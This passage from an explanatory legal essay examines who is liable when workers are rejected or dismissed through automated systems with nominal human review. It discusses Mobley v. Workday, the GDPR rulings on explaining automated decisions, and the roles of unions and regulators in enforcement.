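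It would be fairer to record the names of both the person who approved the dismissal and the manager who set the cut-off, the caseload and what the reviewer sees on screen. The worker should get at least the manager's name, because the manager can change the conditions that led to the mistake. The employer can ask whether another careful person with the same information and workload would have made the same mistake. If so, disciplining the reviewer won't help, because the next reviewer will make the same mistake with the next agent from the complaints line.

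American discrimination law protects reviewers in one way, by making the employer liable regardless of who signed the decision. In Miller v. Maxwell's International (1993), a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the federal age discrimination law. The court reasoned that Congress, having exempted small firms because of their limited resources, could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable.

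The court's other reason was that it expected that an employer that had paid damages because an employee thought he could break the law would "quickly correct that employee's erroneous belief". Employer liability thus spares the reviewer from paying damages but doesn't protect his job, and it may give the employer a reason to discipline him. In Britain he has less protection from damages, because under the Equality Act 2010 an employee who discriminates at work can be personally liable alongside the employer, unless he reasonably relied on the employer's statement that what he was doing was lawful.

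Protecting a reviewer's job takes a separate rule, such as the Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing people for overseeing automated systems. Such a rule helps a reviewer who rejects recommendations. It might not help one who approved a bad recommendation because he had no time to check it, which is the usual situation of someone in a moral crumple zone. Lawmakers could cover him by forbidding discipline for errors that the employer caused by limiting his time or information.

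### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over hiring software is about whether the vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. Suing the vendor makes sense for someone in his position, because he would otherwise have to sue each employer separately and could show each court only one rejection.

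Federal discrimination law applies to employers, and Workday argued that a software company isn't one. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin considered two ways around this:

- An employment agency is covered, but Workday does not qualify as one, because Mobley found the jobs himself and Workday only screened him.
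- An employer's agent is covered too. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this.

She also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, which left disparate impact.

To explain why agents must be liable, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination against thousands of people.

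Not every software supplier is an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Mobley argues that Workday's tools are different because they recommend some candidates and reject others instead of just applying the employer's criteria.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday said 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its platform in that period. The decision was preliminary and mainly meant that potential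 members would be notified of the case. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

The rulings of 2026 have mostly gone against the company:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Job applicants, and not just employees, may bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination |
| 29 May | Workday need not hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data |
| 22 June | Claims under California law may proceed, as may a disability claim about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment |
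| Early July | Workday may not appeal the age ruling immediately |

Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubts that the March ruling changed much, because courts had accepted such claims for years. The date of the refused appeal comes from Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, which reported it on 6 July. The June ruling matters more to other vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own actions, whether or not its customer is also liable. The law can also cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its California headquarters.

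No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying its technology "looks only at job qualifications". On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse class actions on the race, sex, age and disability claims and to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually, and few people can afford to do that over one job application.

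### "None of the decisions"

Workday's main defence is that it "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that employers choose whether to switch on its AI features and that their recruiters choose whom to reject. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", but a recruiter can ignore the grade.

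Lin rejected an early version of this defence in 2025. Workday had argued that it does not "recommend" anyone, apparently because its software cannot reject an applicant without some action by the employer. She answered that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically, so an applicant graded "low" could belong to the collective. A human in the process therefore makes less difference here than under Article 22 of the GDPR, which a European employer can avoid by showing that a person really decided. Workday can take part in a decision even when a recruiter also makes it.

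Montgomery adds that reviewers see the software's finished recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. A recruiter who sees a grade of "low" can't tell whether the applicant lacks a skill or the software failed to recognise it under a different term. The employer's records will show that a person made the choice, but not whether that person had any practical alternative to following the grade.

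This reply shows that recruiters may have been poorly placed to correct the software, but it doesn't show that they followed it. If recruiters at some companies never looked at the grades, the software did not cause the rejections there. Workday stresses this point and says that, of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. It says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups.

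That comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers, so individual stories would look alike even if the software had cut older applicants' chances by a third. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance when a feature is on and when it is off. But Workday also points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, so their expert could not analyse age.

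### Proving that nobody looked

A worker who suspects nominal review has to find out what the reviewer did. The most useful records show when he opened and closed her file, what he could see, what he wrote, and how he handled other cases. If the call centre's log shows that its reviewer approved 30 dismissals between 9:00 and 9:15, he spent an average of 30 seconds on each, which suggests nominal review even to someone who doesn't understand the software. A single 30-second approval proves much less, because her case might have been easy. The best evidence is therefore in the records of other people's cases, which she cannot get by asking for her own file.

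Without records, a claimant has to rely on outward signs. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Lin held that the timing and the number of rejections plausibly supported an inference that software had rejected him. That evidence was enough for the case to proceed but would not prove much at trial, because a recruiter might work at night or in another time zone. An employer that wanted to hide automation could also delay its emails until morning.

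In Europe, under the Pankki S ruling, the dismissed agent could also ask when staff consulted her data and why. If nobody opened her file before the dismissal, the employer will struggle to argue that someone reviewed her case.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which would not properly explain the result. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach that result. A complicated formula is not enough, because she couldn't understand it, but it may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

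That kind of explanation could have saved the agent's job. If the call centre had been required to tell her that averaging six minutes a call instead of eleven would have raised her score from 35 to 58, she could have replied that nobody on the complaints line finishes a call in six minutes.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company may not refuse to explain a decision just by invoking them. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the court found that such a rule conflicts with the GDPR.

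The ruling leaves an important gap where human review is nominal. The right to an explanation under Article 15 covers automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so an employer that says a person decided can argue that it owes no explanation. The worker must then show that the person had no real part in the decision, which is harder without the explanation. Courts can address this problem by making the employer prove what its reviewers did, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. From December 2027, Article 86 of the AI Act should also help workers, because it entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision even if a person took part.

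In the United States, a claimant gets most of the evidence through the court, but Mobley could not get Workday's bias tests this way. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge who handled the May dispute let Workday withhold the tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. A European court can examine a trade secret and decide how much to reveal, but a claimant's need for evidence does not normally override lawyer-client privilege. The judge did order Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

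She also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, but some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring one named company to keep the records on each decision and produce them on request, regardless of its contract with the other company.

### Individuals, unions and authorities

Individual workers know most about their own cases and have the strongest reason to pursue them, but they often do not know that software was involved. Claims Journal reports surveys in which more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation, which experts attribute partly to applicants' ignorance and partly to the difficulty of such cases. Litigation is also slow. Mobley sued in 2023, and the court will still be deciding who can sue together at the hearing in March 2027. Connecticut's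 SB 5, in force since October 2026, removes one obstacle by barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

If five agents from the complaints line each bring their union a dismissal letter, the union can see what the dismissals have in common before anyone has examined the software. Unions can also pay for a case that no single worker could afford. Three unions brought the 2020 case in Bologna in which a court found Deliveroo's system for allocating shifts discriminatory, and a drivers' union supported the claims against Uber in Amsterdam. But a union has to choose which cases to take, and rejected applicants usually have no union to ask.

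Public authorities can demand records without proving that anything went wrong, and can examine every decision a system made instead of one worker's, so they are the best placed to discover that a reviewer approves 30 cases in 15 minutes. But they do not always look. New York City mostly waited for complaints under its law on hiring tools, and the state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city had received only two in two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. California's Labor Commissioner is not required to enforce SB 947, and the EEOC no longer investigates disparate-impact claims.

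Authorities also rarely restore what a worker has lost. The Dutch fine for automated deactivations gives Uber a strong reason to put people in charge of them, but none of the money goes to the drivers. The drivers can cite the authority's findings in their own claims, so they don't have to do the hardest part themselves, which is proving that no human was involved.
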